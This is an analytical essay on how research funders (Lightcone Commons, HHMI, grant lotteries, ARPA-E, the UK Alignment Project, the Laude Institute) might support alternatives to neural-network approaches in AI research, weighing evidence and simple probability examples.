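In July 2026, Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a variant of the S-process. Several funders can share evaluators or bring their own, and anyone can leave before the end of a round. No funder can block another's grant. Funders who like the same project split its cost in proportion to how much they are giving in the round. If one is giving $2 million and another $1 million, and both want a project to have $90,000, they pay $60,000 and $30,000. If the larger funder wants it to have $120,000, that funder pays the extra $30,000 alone.

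Evaluators are allowed to ignore applications outside their own areas, which should relieve some of the pressure that built up in the older fund. Mowshowitz (2026), who has been an evaluator for four rounds, describes that pressure in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* but still thinks well of the S-process overall. Specialisation could help an unusual approach if one of the evaluators knows it, but if none does, they can all skip it.

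Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, which rewards them for persuading funders as well as for being right. A funder with conventional tastes may be easiest to persuade with conventional projects. Lightcone Commons also isn't fully independent of the older fund, because Tallinn and Moskovitz give through both, and Mowshowitz and MIRI's Nate Soares have evaluated for both.

Funders have settled the first round's grants, which Lightcone Commons expected to total about $45 million. It is much too early to say what research the grants will lead to.

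### Paying people instead of projects

The best evidence that a funding method changes the research itself comes from medicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, 2011) studied biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity. The institute chooses people instead of projects, appoints them for five years, is lenient at the first renewal, and lets them change direction without permission. By contrast, the usual grant from the US National Institutes of Health pays for a specified project over three to five years.

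Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the institute's scientists, and compared how each group's output changed. The appointments raised the number of papers by about 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by about 96 per cent. The institute's scientists also published about 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before. One would expect more hits and more flops from scientists who take bigger risks. The institute's scientists also changed the subjects of their papers more than the prizewinners did.

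However, the institute did not choose scientists at random, and it may have spotted promise that their earlier publications did not show. Its scientists also received generous funding and prestige from its name, so leniency may not explain the whole difference.

This suggests that a donor could give a few AI researchers five or more years of salary and computing time and let them decide what to work on. But the institute picked people who were already successful. Most candidates for a similar AI programme would be working on neural networks, and freedom to explore might lead them to better neural networks. To support other paradigms, the donor would have to choose people partly for the approach they work on.

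### Lotteries

Several national funders now choose some grants by lottery. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which fund potentially transformative ideas. A panel checks that each proposal is eligible, and the council then draws lots among those that pass. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when reviewers can't decide between proposals close to the funding line. The British Academy began using a lottery for small grants in 2022.

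A lottery helps unusual work if reviewers consider it good enough but never rank it near the top. Suppose that 40 proposals pass the check, four of them unusual, and there is money for 20. If reviewers always rank the unusual ones slightly too low, none may be funded. With a lottery, the chance that at least one wins is

1 − (20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.95.

In a funding lottery, reviewers can still reject an unusual proposal at the initial check. The lottery also can't correct a shortage of applicants. If 1 per cent of eligible proposals concern alternatives to neural networks, about 1 per cent of the grants will too.

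The published results on grant lotteries are mostly about process. In a survey of Explorer Grant applicants by Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020), 63 per cent accepted the lottery for those grants, but only 40 per cent wanted one for other grants. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on the application, which is disappointing because saving time is one of the main arguments for lotteries. *Oh Laude-y!* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of a one-year fellowship with 300 applicants who each spend a day applying, so the applications take more research time than the fellowship funds. Neither source shows whether lottery winners do more original science than the people reviewers would have chosen.

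### Programme managers and reserved shares

A funder can also let one well-informed person decide. At ARPA-E, the US government's agency for risky energy research, programme directors see the reviewers' scores but don't have to follow them. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney studied the agency's records and found that directors often passed over proposals with higher average scores, and tended to favour those that reviewers disagreed about. The projects promoted this way did not seem to do worse by early measures such as papers and patents, though these give little indication of whether any of the projects will eventually transform the energy industry.

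A manager with wide discretion can start unusual work quickly but also end it quickly, as happened to part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Discretion can reduce variety, as it did when ARPA backed symbolic AI over perceptrons.

Reserving a share of the budget is a more direct protection, since that money can't go to the favoured approach. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) describes the nearest example in AI safety, a pair of special tracks in which separate evaluators have looked since 2024 for projects that promote fairness or freedom. The tracks are defined by values rather than techniques, and their expected budgets aren't guaranteed. In 2025 the fairness evaluators ended up with $1.8 million, less than the expected $2 million to $4 million, while the freedom evaluators had about $14 million.

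A true reserved share would need a minimum that the funder could not take back and a definition of "alternative" that a neural network project couldn't meet just by changing its title. The funder should probably be allowed to save unspent money for a later year, because having to spend the whole share each year would favour weak proposals when good ones are scarce. This method has the most obvious logic, but its record is perhaps the weakest, since there seems to be little evidence on whether such shares have rescued neglected scientific approaches.

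### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools over £27 million from backers that include, according to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud computing business. One might expect a fund with so many backers to support many approaches.

Its call for proposals covered many disciplines, including complexity theory, game theory, cryptography, learning theory and cognitive science, as well as interpretability and the monitoring of AI systems. This could bring in people who have never worked on AI safety, but many of these subjects are ways to study or supervise neural networks. For example, complexity theorists can ask when a debate between two AI systems would lead a human judge to the truth. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, had worked on this question at OpenAI.

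The project thus spreads its funding across methods of aligning advanced AI much more than across kinds of AI, and the call set aside nothing for other paradigms. A theorem from the project might still apply to a system built in another way, and so be useful whichever paradigm won. Some of the backers are AI companies, which doesn't show that they influenced the choice of projects, but they have little reason to pay for a rival to their products.

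### Many small grants or a few larger bets

The main objection to funding several approaches is that it wastes money. A donor who insists on variety may fund weak work and may spread the money so thinly that no approach gets the minimum it needs. The average grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round was about $550,000, which can pay for a few theorists but not for a large new AI system.

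A donor who cannot adequately fund every alternative can fund fewer of them. Suppose that a donor has $30 million and there are six alternatives, each of which needs $10 million to have a 10 per cent chance of an important result. Giving each of them $5 million would achieve nothing. With $10 million each, three alternatives chosen at random would have a 27 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

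The donor could also run a small trial of each of the six approaches before choosing. If each trial costs $1 million, the donor can still fully fund two approaches. If the donor learns nothing from the trials, the chance of success falls to 19 per cent. The trials are worth their cost only if they help the donor pick two approaches that each have at least about a 15 per cent chance of success.

The Laude Institute, founded by the venture capitalist Andy Konwinski, is using this kind of design with $17.25 million of US government money alongside private funds. According to Bak-Coleman, a committee gives eight teams $250,000 each, and after six months they compete for a $10 million, multi-year round. Bak-Coleman compares the programme to a start-up accelerator and objects that its topics lean towards what industry wants.

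Six months is also probably too short for teams to build an impressive demonstration of most new kinds of AI. If the judges compare demonstrations, they will reward the approach with the best existing tools, which is nearly always neural networks. They could instead ask each team to answer the question its approach most depends on, such as whether a method that works on ten variables still works on a thousand. A good answer would justify the next payment even if the system couldn't do anything useful yet.

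Donors learn more about an approach when it fails after a well-funded trial than when an underfunded project fails, since that project may only have lacked money. Larger grants don't solve the problem of weak work, though, because a donor can lose $10 million on a bad idea as easily as $500,000.
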